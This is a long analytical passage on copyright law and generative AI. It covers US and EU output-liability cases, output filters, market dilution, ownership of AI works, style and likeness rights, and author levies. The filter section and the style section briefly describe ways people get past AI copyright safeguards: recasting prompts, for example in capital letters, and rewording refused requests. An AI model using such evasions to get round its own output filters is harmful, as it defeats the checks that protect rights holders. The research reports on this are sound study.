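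*Cox v. Sony* made contributory claims much harder in March 2026. Record labels had sued an internet provider over its subscribers' piracy, and the Supreme Court held that a company must intend the infringement to be liable, so knowing about it is not enough. Arnold & Porter's *Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Copyright Liability In Cox* (2026) predicted "profound implications" for many online businesses.

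The effect on the OpenAI litigation was quick. In April 2025 Judge Stein had let news publishers' contributory claims proceed. The New York Times had supplied hundreds of pages of examples, according to Bloomberg Law's *Examples Boosted News Outlets' OpenAI Claims, Judge Says* (2025). In June 2026 the Times abandoned its claim, according to *New York Times abandons contributory infringement claim v. OpenAI* (2026) on ChatGPT Is Eating the World, a blog that tracks these lawsuits. Stein then refused to let the Times and the Daily News bring new versions of the claim against Microsoft, according to the same blog's *Judge Stein denies news plaintiffs leave to add new contributory infringement claim* (2026). The examples can still support a claim that OpenAI itself made the copies.

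Some contributory infringement claims against AI companies survive. A court let one proceed against NVIDIA, whose toolkit for building models allegedly included scripts that downloaded The Pile, a dataset containing the plaintiffs' books. Frankfurt Kurnit's *How courts are starting to apply Cox* stresses that the ruling depended on those scripts, not on the toolkit as a whole. General chatbots rarely have a component with such an obvious infringing use.

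*Cox* also weakens a disincentive to filter outputs that the older law created. In October 2025 Judge Eumi Lee let the publishers' secondary claims against Anthropic go ahead, partly because the company's guardrails against lyrics suggested that it knew what users were generating. Complete Music Update's *Anthropic's own guardrails revive full copyright lawsuit from litigious music publishers* describes the guardrails as proof of knowledge, which goes too far, since Lee was deciding only whether the claims were plausible. Even so, a developer reading the ruling might reasonably have wondered whether to build a filter at all. After *Cox*, knowledge matters less, but a filter could still count as evidence that the developer can control outputs, which would help a vicarious claim.

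### Where the American cases stand

By early November 2026, courts had not yet ruled on outputs in the main American cases. At a hearing on 30 October, Lee called Anthropic's fair use arguments "slippery" and said she could not get clear answers about which categories of output were at issue, according to Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'*. On 4 November a judge dismissed the publishers' claims against Anthropic and its chief executive over more than 20,000 other songs, but Law360's *Anthropic And CEO Beat Lyric Infringement Claims, For Now* notes that the publishers may amend their complaint.

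*Summary judgment briefing gets pushed back in OpenAI MDL suit* (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, 2026) reported in March that the last written arguments for summary judgment in the OpenAI litigation were due on 6 November and that no hearing date had been set.

Midjourney argues that *Cox* defeats the studios' contributory claim because nothing shows that Midjourney displayed protected material or encouraged users to produce it, according to Mealey's *Discovery Ruling, Post-Cox Claim Viability Briefed In Midjourney AI Case* (2026). The studios reply that Midjourney intended to help users infringe and that its motion does not address their vicarious claim, according to MLex's *Warner, Disney oppose judgment in US copyright case against Midjourney* (2026). The court had not decided the motion by mid-October. It had approved an agreement under which Midjourney must give the studios' lawyers a complete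 copy of the data behind its video model and versions 4 to 8 of its image models, according to PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge approves a protocol under which Midjourney must copy all image* (2026). In an older case by the artist Sarah Andersen and others against Stability AI, the court had scheduled a summary judgment hearing for 4 November 2026, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Status of all 51 copyright lawsuits v. AI* (2025).

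Programmers sued GitHub on a different claim, under the US rule against removing copyright information such as an author's name. PayAuthors' *Anthropic tells Judge Lee the Ninth Circuit's Doe v. GitHub ruling supports* (2026) reports that an appeals court upheld the dismissal of those claims in September 2026. Anthropic promptly cited the ruling in its defense against the music publishers' similar claim.

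### Retrieved articles and *Like Company v Google*

Retrieval raises separate questions because the system copies an article when a user asks about it, whether or not it was trained on that article. The EU's first case on this arose from an article that Like Company's site about Lake Balaton published on 21 July 2023. It reported that Kozsó, a Hungarian singer, wanted to bring freshwater dolphins to an aquarium at the lake. Someone later asked Google's chatbot to summarize the article in Hungarian.

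The chatbot described a special pool 25 metres long, 15 metres wide and 5 metres deep that would hold 1,000 cubic metres of water, although a pool of that size would hold 1,875. It added that critics feared for the dolphins. Rijo reports that none of these details were in the article. Yet according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Summary of the request for a preliminary ruling* (2025), the Hungarian court described the dispute as one about chatbot text "partially identical" to a publisher's site.

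Wolters Kluwer's *Do AI models dream of dolphins in lake Balaton?* calls it highly improbable, on the facts the court established, that anything the chatbot copied came from its training. At the hearing, a judge asked Google's lawyer whether chatbots risk repeating memorised text. Hong reports for Courthouse News that the lawyer conceded it cannot be ruled out completely with statistical systems, but saw no evidence of it in this case. Guadamuz (2026), in *An end to the input-output dichotomy in AI copyright?*, objected to some of Szpunar's questions that day. Guadamuz thinks courts should treat training and outputs as separate acts, as Szpunar's opinion does, and sees retrieval as closer to a live search.

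*Abogado General Szpunar* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2026) considers the copying in stages. A chatbot that fetches an article may make technical copies of it, which can be lawful or unlawful depending on the circumstances and are a problem if the chatbot bypassed an effective technical barrier such as a paywall. The chatbot's answer is itself a reproduction if readers can recognise so much of the article's form of expression in it that they no longer need the original. The provider also makes the article available to the public if its answers systematically show that expression.

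Suppose the *Courier* reports a flood. A chatbot that gives the height of the river, the number of people who left their homes and the mayor's name has copied only facts. If it retells the reporter's account of a farmer stranded on a barn roof, with the same details in the same order, it has probably copied expression, even if it rewords every sentence.

On this test, Szpunar thinks the dolphin summary does not appear to infringe. The invented pool misled the reader but was not copied from the article. This result is odd for Like Company, because a false summary may keep readers away just as well as an accurate one. William Fry explains that the company complains of lost visits and advertising. Szpunar's test protects it from those losses only when the chatbot has also copied its expression.

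Reuters' *Setback for Google as EU court adviser warns AI chatbot may breach* (2026) suggests that a ruling against Google could help such sites survive and force the company to pay fees. That seems optimistic if the judges follow Szpunar, since Google could avoid many claims by making its summaries more factual. Competition law might help the sites more. Schrepel points out that the European Commission opened an investigation into the same conduct eleven months before the opinion.

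In *Preserving balance in the EU digital single market*, a study that Google funded, Bonadio and Guadamuz (2026) argue that paraphrased summaries can fall outside the publishers' right, which does not cover "very short extracts". Their argument is strongest for a two-line answer and much weaker for a summary that covers the whole article. Szpunar rightly refuses to treat paraphrase as a complete defence.

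Szpunar would hold the provider liable if the infringing use is inherent in its business model, or if the provider has failed to take suitable measures to counter such uses credibly and effectively. He thinks Google seems to have such measures, but the Hungarian court will need evidence of that.

### Strict liability, reasonable care or a safe harbour

A legislature writing a training exception could adopt Szpunar's standard for all outputs, or choose a rule that is harder or easier on providers.

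| Rule | When the provider pays for a copied chapter | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | Always | Providers have a reason to block lawful answers too |
| Reasonable safeguards | If it did not take credible steps to prevent copying | The author needs evidence that the provider holds |
| Safe harbour | If it had no adequate filter or ignored a notice | Copies made before the notice go unpaid |

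Strict liability is simple for authors, who don't have to show that anyone was careless. It also makes sense for a company that sells access to its own model, because it can spread the cost over its customers. It makes less sense for the bookshop, which cannot inspect the model's training data and may not be able to change its filters. The bookshop could ask the developer to agree by contract to cover such claims, though a small shop has little bargaining power. Strict liability also can't do much about open-weight models, since their developers cannot control what people do after downloading them.

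The safe harbour is modelled on a US law that since 1998 has protected websites that host users' posts, provided that they remove infringing ones on notice. A chatbot can write the same page again for another user, so a notice would have to add the work to a filter that checks future answers. Article 17 of the EU's 2019 copyright directive already requires something similar of large video-sharing sites. The Court of Justice upheld it in 2022 on the understanding that sites may not use filters that cannot adequately tell lawful uploads from unlawful ones.

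It would be reasonable to combine these rules. A provider that has received a copy of a song lyric or a novel can block long word-for-word passages fairly easily, so it should be strictly liable for those after a notice. A duty of reasonable care is fairer for paraphrases and characters, because even judges disagree about when a paraphrase is substantially similar to a novel, and a provider cannot easily decide this. Providers that sign the copyright chapter of the EU's voluntary code of practice have already promised to reduce the risk of infringing outputs.

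### What filters catch and miss

A developer can check outputs against an index of works by cutting each work into overlapping runs of, say, ten words and storing a digital fingerprint of each run. Before the chatbot adds a word to its answer, the software checks whether that word would complete one of these runs. If it would, the chatbot must use a different word.

Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) built a filter of this kind in *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy*. It stopped all verbatim copying, but the researchers could still recover near-copies of training text, for example by writing the prompt in capital letters. ChatGPT's slightly altered lyrics in the GEMA case suggest that near-copies also arise when nobody is trying to evade a filter. A filter with looser matching would catch more of them, but would also block more lawful quotations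 and common phrases.

Even a filter with a low rate of false alarms can block many lawful answers. As an invented example, suppose a chatbot gives 100 million answers a day, of which one in 10,000 would infringe. A filter that catches 95% of those and wrongly blocks 0.1% of the rest would stop 9,500 infringing answers and miss 500. It would also block about 100,000 lawful ones, more than ten for each infringement it prevented. Developers can block fewer lawful answers by applying the strictest checks only to requests for lyrics or book chapters.

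ICLE proposed YouTube's Content ID as a model. YouTube's *Copyright Transparency Report* (2021) counted more than 722 million Content ID claims in the first half of 2021. Uploaders disputed about 0.5% of them and won 60% of those disputes, so more than two million claims failed. The true number of errors may be much higher, because many uploaders don't bother to dispute a claim. Matching a recording is also easier than recognising a paraphrase.

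As a separate safeguard, developers train models to decline requests for protected text. These refusals are only partly reliable, as the attempts to extract *Harry Potter* from commercial chatbots showed.

Developers can also reduce copying by removing duplicates from the data before training. *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (Lee, Ippolito and colleagues, 2021) found that more than 1% of the text its models produced without a prompt was copied word for word from the training data, and that removing duplicates cut this about tenfold. Those models were tiny by current standards, and larger ones memorise more, so the figures can't be applied directly to today's chatbots.

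Image generators need other tools because a new picture of Batman may not match any existing picture. According to JD Supra's *Ruh-Roh! Major Studios Charge AI Generator Midjourney With Copyright Violations*, Warner's complaint alleges that Midjourney lacks three safeguards: excluding protected works from training, rejecting infringing prompts and screening outputs. Rejecting the word "Batman" is easy, but users can get around it by describing the costume, and it also blocks requests for lawful parodies. Excluding the films from training would work better, but it would take away much of what a training exception permits.

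Courts can supervise guardrails on a model's outputs without stopping training. In the publishers' case against Anthropic, Judge Lee refused to ban training on lyrics for the time being but left in place an earlier order on guardrails for Claude's outputs (Music Business Worldwide, *UMG's AI training injunction request shot down by judge in Anthropic lawsuit*). Interim orders like this give rights holders some protection during lawsuits that take years.

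### Whether one author can sue

One objection is that such claims are useful only to companies as large as Universal and Disney. The New York Times could pay staff and lawyers to collect hundreds of pages of copied answers. A novelist can't see other people's chats, and her own tests may find nothing. If a chatbot reproduces a page of her book once in 200 attempts, she has only about a one in ten chance of seeing it in 20 tries, even if thousands of other people have received it.

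A lawsuit could also cost her more than she recovers. In the United States, the usual minimum award is $750 per work, which would pay for less than two hours of a lawyer's time at an illustrative $400 an hour. If she wins, a court can order the other side to pay her legal fees, but generally only if she registered the book before the infringement began. In countries without a minimum award, she might recover almost nothing.

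A small-claims tribunal would reduce legal costs. The United States has had a Copyright Claims Board since 2022, which can award up to $30,000 per case. But defendants may decline to take part, and a developer facing thousands of similar claims has a strong incentive to decline. Making the process compulsory for AI providers would be more useful than raising the award limit, though in the United States it might conflict with the right to a jury trial.

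Collective action has a better record than individual suits. GEMA won its case against OpenAI without any songwriter having to sue. But few novelists or illustrators have an organisation able and willing to bring such a case, and class actions are difficult because models memorise some works more than others.

A system like Content ID would shift the work of finding copies to the provider. The novelist would submit her book to the provider, which would check its answers against the text, block long matches and tell her how often they occurred. Each provider would need a secure copy of the book, which some authors would understandably refuse to supply. A body independent of the developers could instead run a shared index of fingerprints, so that authors submit each work only once and small providers don't have to build their own systems. The index would work well for a novel and reasonably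 well for a photograph, but an illustrator whose character turns up in new poses would still have to search for copies herself.

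## Outputs that compete without copying, and who owns them

A fingerprint index would detect a chatbot's copy of the lighthouse novel, but not a thousand new lighthouse novels that share no sentences or characters with it, even if readers bought those instead. Losing sales this way is called market dilution, and rights over outputs do not cover it. In the United States, the novelist can still argue that the lost sales count against fair use when a court judges the training. A statute that permits training would remove that argument.

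### *Kadrey v. Meta*

Thirteen authors sued Meta for copying their books to train its Llama models. In *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2025), decided that June, Judge Chhabria considered three ways the copying might have hurt the market for their books. He rejected one because Llama reproduced only short fragments of the books, and another, lost licence fees, because the argument was circular. He thought the third, market dilution, could win cases.

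He reasoned that "indirect substitution is still substitution". Someone who buys a romance novel written by a language model instead of one written by a person has replaced the human's book, even if the model copied none of it. He knew of no earlier use of copyrighted works with anything near the same potential to flood a market with competing works. He expected the harm to vary. Fans of a famous writer would probably stay loyal, but AI books could "prevent the next Agatha Christie from getting noticed" (quoted in Publishers Weekly).

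Meta won because the authors had barely raised market dilution. Chhabria noted that they mentioned it in neither their complaint nor their motion for summary judgment. According to an extract published by Barry Sookman (2025), a Canadian copyright lawyer, any evidence a jury could have used would have sent the fourth factor to trial. The authors had none, and Meta had evidence on its side, so the factor "can only favor Meta". The Authors Guild (2025) describes this as a win on "technical grounds". That is too kind to the plaintiffs' case, because the fourth factor depends on evidence of harm. But the ruling covers only the authors who sued, and Chhabria predicted that plaintiffs with better evidence would often win. He also rejected Meta's suggestion that making developers pay would be against the public interest, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's summary, *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms,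 Inc*.

He left future plaintiffs four questions. Can the model write books that substitute for theirs, now or soon? Do those books compete in the same markets? How many sales do they take, and is the number growing? And how would the threat differ if developers could not copy the plaintiffs' books?

The last question is the hardest. Suppose the lighthouse novelist sold 10,000 copies a year before chatbots and sells 7,000 now. If developers had trained only on licensed books and books out of copyright, their chatbots would still write passable sea stories, and she might sell 7,500. The unlicensed copying then accounts for only 500 of her 3,000 lost sales. Even those 500 result from copying everybody's novels. If developers had left out only hers, the chatbots would write just as well and she would still sell 7,000. Almost any author who sues alone would therefore lose if the question is read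 strictly. A legislature doesn't face this difficulty, because it decides for all books at once.

### The Copyright Office and *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS*

The Copyright Office had endorsed the theory a month before Chhabria did. In its May 2025 report, which doesn't bind courts, the Office conceded that dilution was "uncharted territory" for the fourth factor but found support for it in the statute's wording and purpose. The Office's example is also a romance novel. If thousands of AI-written romance novels go on sale, readers will probably buy fewer of the human-written ones the model was trained on, and will have more trouble finding them. The Office would count harm even from outputs that resemble a work only in style.

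The first appeals court ruling on AI training and fair use involved much more direct competition. ROSS Intelligence, a start-up, sold a legal search engine. Its rival Westlaw, owned by Thomson Reuters, adds headnotes, which are short summaries of each point of law, to court opinions. The appeals opinion, *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc* (Montgomery-Reeves, 2026), describes how a contractor wrote about 25,000 training memos for ROSS, each pairing a legal question with passages from opinions that answered it well or badly. The writers took many of the questions from Westlaw's headnotes, and the trial judge found it beyond reasonable dispute that 2,243 headnotes had been copied.

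ROSS's customers typed a question and got back passages from judicial opinions, which are free for anyone to use. They never saw Westlaw's headnotes. But ROSS advertised against Westlaw at similar prices, and some law firms switched. The Third Circuit called this "no more than an ordinary copyright case" and held on 29 September 2026 that the use was not fair, because ROSS had used the headnotes for a highly similar purpose, to compete directly with Westlaw. ROSS had already closed in 2021, blaming the cost of the lawsuit, according to Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Upholds Thomson Reuters' Landmark Win in AI Training Lawsuit* (2026).

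If copyright controlled only outputs, ROSS would have won, because its outputs contained nothing Thomson Reuters owned. An exception like the EU's would probably have let Thomson Reuters opt out. An exception without an opt-out might have left the company with only a contract claim. This is the clearest American example so far of what a rights holder would give up under the reform.

Commentators disagree about how much the ruling helps novelists. Madigan's *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* (2026) gives the Copyright Alliance's view in its title. Authors Alliance, in *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026), calls the decision a disservice to fair use and thinks the court misapplied merger, the doctrine that copyright does not protect wording when an idea can be expressed in only a few ways. Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling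 May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that the court set generative AI aside, but that lawyers expect to test the ruling's reach almost immediately.

Jahner (2026), in *First AI Copyright Appeal's Reach Hinges on Market Impact Issue*, points out that headnotes are less creative than novels, which should have made ROSS's copying easier to excuse, but that ROSS also competed more directly with its source. A general chatbot answers tax questions and writes code, and very few of its answers replace a novel. A company that sold a romance-writing service trained on romance novels would be in much the same position as ROSS.

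### Competition as such

Two days before Chhabria ruled, Alsup had taken the opposite view in the Anthropic case. He likened the authors' complaint to complaining that teaching schoolchildren to write well produces an explosion of competing works. In his opinion in *Like Company v Google Ireland Limited* (2026), Szpunar likewise takes the view that copyright does not prevent competition as such. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, gave *Market Dilution or Market Delusion* (2026) the subtitle "Competition Is Not Infringement".

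American precedent gives this view considerable support. In the 2 Live Crew case, the Supreme Court said that a parody may kill demand for the original, as a savage review might, without causing any harm that copyright recognises. Accolade won against Sega even though its games competed with Sega's own. Copyright is meant to encourage new works, so it would be odd to count them as harm.

Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, answer that the objection concerns the wrong act. A thousand people who read Barbara Cartland and then write romances compete with her without copying, whereas a developer has made copies that need a legal excuse. It is fair to consider how the copying affects her sales before granting that excuse. This explains the fourth fair use factor well. It is less convincing as a reason for a legislature to forbid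 training, because the same competition would not count as a harm if the model had learned from other books.

This reflects a disagreement about whose works the law should encourage. If the aim is simply more books, large numbers of AI novels are a success, but if the aim is to keep people writing, they become a problem once enough people stop. American law gives some support to the second view, since it refuses copyright to works with no human author. Even that view requires evidence of harm, though, and Chhabria had only a prediction.

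### What readers prefer

Chakrabarty and colleagues tested whether readers would accept AI writing as a substitute for human writing. They recruited 28 writers from leading American graduate programmes in creative writing and paid them $75 for each passage of up to 450 words in the style of one of 50 authors, including Han Kang, Salman Rushdie and Margaret Atwood. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro got the same instructions as the writers, with 20 sample passages and a description of the author's style.

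The researchers then bought ebooks of the complete works of 30 living authors and fine-tuned a separate version of GPT-4o on each author's books, leaving out the passages that the writers and models had to emulate. The 28 writers and 516 college-educated general readers compared human and AI passages without knowing which was which, making 10,920 judgements in all. The table shows how often they chose the AI passage. The figures for models that had only been prompted are calculated from the study's odds ratios.

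| Readers | Question | Prompted model | Model tuned on the author |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained writers | Closer to the author's style? | 29% | 74% |
| Trained writers | Better written? | 27% | 58% |
| General readers | Closer to the author's style? | 51% | 80% |
| General readers | Better written? | 57% | 70% |

Tuning therefore turned a clear loss among expert readers into a win, and the researchers found that no tuned output repeated the author's text word for word. A leading AI detector flagged 97% of the prompted passages as AI-written, but only 3% of the tuned ones. The median cost of tuning a model and generating 100,000 words was $81, while the writers would have charged $25,000 for a manuscript of that length. The $81 covers only raw text, which someone would still have to turn into a novel.

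Because the researchers bought the books, a developer could do the same under a training exception that requires lawful access, unless the author had opted out.

The study is weaker evidence of lost sales than its title suggests. Readers compared AI writing with graduate students' imitations of authors such as Margaret Atwood, not with the authors' own work, so the result mainly concerns the market for imitations. Each tuned model contributed one passage, so the right-hand column rests on 30 pieces of AI writing. General readers also hardly agreed on which passage was better. The test used 450-word excerpts with the author's name removed, which nobody buys. Chakrabarty and colleagues think their results undermine Chhabria's guess that famous authors are safe, but a blind test can't settle that because much of these authors' protection comes from their names.

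But the models date from 2024, and newer ones write better. The researchers also cite a *New York Times* quiz in which more than 86,000 readers compared human and AI passages and 54% preferred the AI ones. It would now be hard to argue that AI prose is too poor to compete. Whether people will knowingly buy it is a separate question, and the answer may depend more on price than on quality.

### What happened to commissions and sales

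Online marketplaces offer evidence of what people pay for. In *Who Is AI Replacing?*, Demirci, Hannane and Zhu (2025) analysed more than a million job posts on a large freelancing platform between July 2021 and July 2023. They compared work that chatbots could do, such as writing and coding, with manual work and work that needs a human presence. Within eight months of ChatGPT's release, posts for work that chatbots could do had fallen by 21% relative to the other group, and posts for writing by about 30%. Posts for image work fell by about 17% after image generators became popular.

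These effects are large for early, rather clumsy tools. But most writing jobs on such a platform are for product descriptions and web copy, where the client wants usable text and doesn't care who wrote it. Job posts also measure demand for new work rather than sales of existing books, and only those sales bear directly on the market for a work that a developer copied.

Goldberg and Lam (2025), in *Generative AI in Equilibrium*, studied a case closer to dilution as the Copyright Office describes it. They compared an online image marketplace before and after it admitted AI pictures. The number of pictures on sale rose sharply and buyers benefited, but AI pictures appeared to crowd out artists who did not use AI. The same may be happening with books. In September 2023 Amazon limited self-publishing authors to three new titles a day, which still allows one account more than a thousand a year.

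There is fair evidence that AI outputs take work from some illustrators and copywriters, but little evidence so far that they have cut the sales of particular novels. None of these studies answers Chhabria's fourth question, because each compares the market before and after AI arrived rather than comparing AI trained on unlicensed works with AI trained without them. A developer could approximate that second comparison by training two models, one with modern novels and one without, and testing which stories readers prefer. Until someone publishes such a test, courts will have to guess how much of the harm copying caused.

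### Who owns what the machine writes

A legislature that permits training could still try to protect human authors by refusing copyright to the AI outputs that compete with them. The United States already refuses it. Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist, applied to register a picture and named his AI system as its only author. A federal appeals court held in March 2025 that a work's author must be human, and the Supreme Court declined to hear his case in March 2026.

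Few people want to name a machine as author, so the more important disputes are about whether the people who use one are authors. In January 2025 the US Copyright Office concluded that prompts alone do not give users enough control over the result to make them its authors. Users can still own what they add, such as edits or the selection and arrangement of AI material. Jason Allen, who won an art prize in Colorado with a picture made in Midjourney, said he had used at least 624 prompts. The Office refused to register the picture because he would not disclaim the AI-generated parts, and he sued in 2024. Other countries may set a different standard. In 2023 a Beijing court recognised copyright in an image because the user's choice of prompts and settings reflected his own judgement.

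British law goes furthest towards protecting machine-made works. Section 9(3) of the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988 covers literary, dramatic, musical and artistic works that a computer generates without a human author. It treats whoever made "the arrangements necessary for the creation of the work" as the author, and protection lasts 50 years. For a chatbot's story, that person could be the user who wrote the prompt or the company that built the model. Courts have rarely applied the section. It is also hard to reconcile with the modern test of originality, which requires a work to reflect its author's own creative choices, because the works it covers have no human author.

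The British government said it would prefer to remove this protection in the March 2026 report that abandoned its preferred training exception. Removing it would require legislation and would not affect works that people make with AI's help, which qualify for ordinary copyright. The separate British copyright in sound recordings would also remain. It doesn't depend on a human composer, so the producer of an AI song could still stop others from copying the recording.

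The argument for denying ownership of AI outputs is commercial. If nobody owns an AI novel, a rival can copy it the day it appears and sell it for less. A publisher that wants a novel it can protect from copying, license to a film studio and sell for decades therefore has a reason to pay a human author. The rule also requires no opt-outs, audits of training data or lawsuits by novelists.

It probably helps most with expensive works. A studio that spends $100 million on a film needs to be able to stop copies, and will keep people involved so that it can. But dilution comes from cheap works, for which exclusivity hardly matters. Chakrabarty and colleagues calculated a cost of $81 for the raw text of a book. A seller who earned $2 a copy would recover that after 41 sales, long before a copyist noticed the book. A company that uses a chatbot to write its product descriptions, or plays AI music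 in its shops, doesn't care whether a competitor copies the text or music.

A publisher can also regain some protection by having someone rewrite the chapters, and outsiders will struggle to tell which sentences a person wrote. Copying the book on the assumption that a machine wrote it would therefore be risky, particularly when a detector misses 97% of tuned text. Applicants for US registration must disclose AI-generated material, but neither copyright nor sale requires registration.

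Supporters of denying copyright to AI outputs tend to overlook that works nobody owns can be free. A free lighthouse story competes with a novelist's book on the same subject at least as hard as one that costs five dollars. Denying copyright makes it less profitable to flood a market with such works, but it also lowers their price. The rule is sensible because a machine needs no incentive to write, but it will not protect many authors from substitution.

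### Style, voice and likeness

Other proposals would protect the person whose work or identity the output imitates, and these are most advanced for voices and faces. American courts have long given famous singers some protection against imitators. In 1988 Bette Midler won an appeal against Ford, which had hired a former backing singer to imitate her in an advertisement after Midler turned the job down. Copyright would not have helped her, because Ford had a licence for the song and nobody copied her recording.

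Tennessee extended such protection to AI imitations in 2024 with its ELVIS Act, which gives everyone a right in their voice, including simulations of it. The Act also covers suppliers of software whose main purpose is to produce a particular person's voice or likeness without permission. The NO FAKES bill, which members of Congress reintroduced in April 2025, would create a national right against unauthorised digital replicas and require websites to remove them when notified. In 2025 the Danish government proposed letting people object to realistic AI imitations of their face, body and voice.

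These rights fit easily alongside a training exception. A singer can stop a fake duet whether or not the developer was allowed to train on her records. The rights do little for writers, though, because readers don't recognise a novelist by her voice or face.

Novelists and illustrators would need a right in style, which legislators have been reluctant to create. In July 2024 the Copyright Office recommended a federal law on digital replicas but advised against including artistic style. That advice seems right, because a style usually has many sources, while a voice belongs to one person. If the lighthouse novelist owned short, clipped sentences about the sea, she would have a claim against human writers who write that way, and Hemingway's estate might have a claim against her.

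Chakrabarty and colleagues suggest narrower rules. They would deny fair use to a developer that tunes a model on one author's books to imitate that author. Developers of general models could train on the same books but would have to prevent imitations of individual authors, except parodies. Some chatbots already decline requests for a story "in the style of" a named writer, though users can get around these refusals. The researchers also suggest prominent labels on AI works. These would be cheap, but nobody knows how much they would change what people buy, since readers in the study never saw such labels.

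A rule on tuned models seems the most workable of these, and Tennessee's law offers a template. A legislature could exclude from the training exception any model built mainly to imitate one living author or sold under that author's name. A court could decide such cases from the training set and the advertising, without defining a style. The exclusion would not affect students, parodists or general chatbots.

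A likeness law or a rule on tuned models would protect Margaret Atwood better than the little-known lighthouse novelist. Few people would tune a model on a writer they have never heard of, and a right in her name is worth little if readers don't know it. The lighthouse novelist loses sales to the large number of AI-generated books that don't imitate her in particular, and neither measure would cover those.

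## Paying authors without asking their permission

A legislature that lets developers train on novels without consent can still require them to pay authors. A novelist could then receive money even if she loses sales to AI books that don't copy her work. In return, she would lose the power to refuse training, or would have to opt out to prevent it. Governments and scholars have mostly discussed three ways to raise the money: a levy on AI products, a statutory licence and an extended collective licence.

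### A levy on finished products

In *Win-Win* (2025), Martin Senftleben, a copyright scholar at the University of Amsterdam, proposes leaving training free and charging companies when they bring a trained system to market. He thinks the EU's approach of seeking payment before training is likely to hold back AI development. Under his scheme, a developer would not have to look for opt-outs, list its sources or pay anyone until it had a product to sell.

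*Generative AI and Author Remuneration* (2023) proposes that collecting societies manage a levy on generative AI and use it for social and cultural funds that support human authors. An author might then get a grant instead of a royalty. Germany has charged a levy on recording equipment on similar grounds since the 1960s, because nobody could stop people from taping music at home.

Senftleben gives several arguments for paying authors. One is that a machine can take over their market only because it analysed their works, so they should share in the revenue. Another is that human art can expose what is wrong with a society and open new directions, which he thinks AI cannot do. The first argument is safer because it doesn't depend on what machines can create.

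Because the levy falls on the product, it also covers the harm from market dilution. But a developer that trained only on licensed books or on Victorian novels would owe it too, unless the law gave that developer a discount. Charging such a developer makes sense if the levy compensates authors for competition, but little sense if, as Szpunar argues, copyright does not protect anyone from competition as such.

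The legislature also has to decide which revenue counts. A flat percentage of a general chatbot's revenue would include money from uses such as writing code. A levy only on services that generate stories, pictures or music would be better targeted, but a company that sells one subscription for everything could keep disputing how much of that revenue to count.

### A statutory licence, and India's version of it

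Under a statutory licence, the law gives every developer permission in return for a set fee. Thomsons, an Australian law firm, describes a version that the Australian government put out for consultation in October 2025, in which a developer would need one licence for each category of material. Australia already has statutory licences for copying by schools and government and for retransmitting broadcasts. The licence would spare developers thousands of negotiations and bring in money for rights holders who are willing to license but in no position to negotiate, although no rights holder could refuse to take part.

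India came closest to adopting a compulsory licence for AI training. In December 2025, a committee set up by the commerce ministry published a working paper proposing that developers could train on any work they could lawfully access, with no opt-out for copyright holders. Developers would pay a percentage of their worldwide revenue once they put a system on the market, at a rate set by a government-appointed committee. A single non-profit body would collect the money and distribute it through collecting societies, and authors who belonged to no society could register their works to claim a share.

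The Digital Creators Coalition (2026), an alliance of creative-industry groups that opposes such licences, wrote in November that India had not moved forward with the scheme after objections from the US government, creators and the technology sector. In February, Nasscom, the Indian technology industry's association, had urged the government to study the market before legislating, because legislation might displace commercial deals that were "quietly working".

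Basing the fee on worldwide revenue makes it hard to avoid, because a company can't reduce it by booking its Indian sales elsewhere. But if twenty countries each charged 3%, a developer would owe 60% of its worldwide revenue.

### An extended collective licence

Under an extended collective licence, a developer asks a collecting society for permission instead of asking each author. The society negotiates a fee with the developer, and the law extends the deal to non-members who create the same kind of work, though they can withdraw. Nordic countries have used such licences since the 1960s, originally for broadcasting. Article 12 of the EU's 2019 copyright directive allows member states to use them if the society is representative, treats non-members equally and lets anyone withdraw at any time.

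The society can also refuse to license the works, so a developer has to negotiate the fee with it. Under a statutory licence, a developer has guaranteed access to the works and argues only about the rate.

Thomsons notes that authors who withdraw can still negotiate their own deals, and that the licence loses value to developers if many withdraw. Lawenda's crawl of European websites suggests that few small owners would withdraw, but large publishers and record labels probably would. The licence might then cover mostly works that no developer would have paid much for.

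A society's members may also disagree about whether it should sell this right at all. In November 2024, Spain's culture ministry published a draft decree on extended licences for AI, then withdrew it two months later after creators objected.

| | Levy | Statutory licence | Extended collective licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | Companies that sell AI products | Developers that train on works | Developers that sign the licence |
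| Base | Revenue from AI products | A set fee; in India's plan, a share of worldwide revenue | A negotiated fee |
| Who collects | Collecting societies | A body named in the law | A representative collecting society |
| How authors benefit | Grants or royalties, depending on the scheme | Royalties, usually after registering | Royalties under the society's rules |
| Can an author refuse? | No | No | Yes, by withdrawing |

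### What one novelist would receive

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose AI companies earn $2 billion a year in the lighthouse novelist's country and owe a 3% levy, which raises $60 million. Collecting societies keep a tenth for their costs, leaving $54 million. Books get a quarter of that, or $13.5 million, and news, music, pictures, film and code share the rest.

If the society divides the money equally among 500,000 eligible books, each earns $27. Her publisher takes half, so she gets $13.50 a year.

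If it divides the money by sales instead, and those books sell a total of 90 million copies a year, each copy earns 15 cents. Her 7,000 copies earn $1,050, of which she keeps $525. A poet who sells 100 copies keeps $7.50.

In the earlier example of market dilution, the author lost 3,000 sales a year to AI books, 500 of them because developers had trained on unlicensed works. At a royalty of $2 a copy, losing those 500 sales cost her $1,000, and losing all 3,000 cost her $6,000. Dividing payments among authors by sales therefore compensates her for about half of the loss that copying caused, and less than a tenth of her total loss.

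Senftleben's cultural funds would avoid such tiny payments. The same $13.5 million would fund 1,350 grants of $10,000, each of which could give a writer several months to work. A committee would choose the recipients, and most authors would get nothing.

An extended licence might bring her about as little. If one developer pays $10 million a year for books, the society keeps a tenth of the money, and a fifth of the books have been withdrawn, each of the remaining 400,000 books earns $22.50 a year. Her share of that is $11.25. She would get this amount from every developer that signs.

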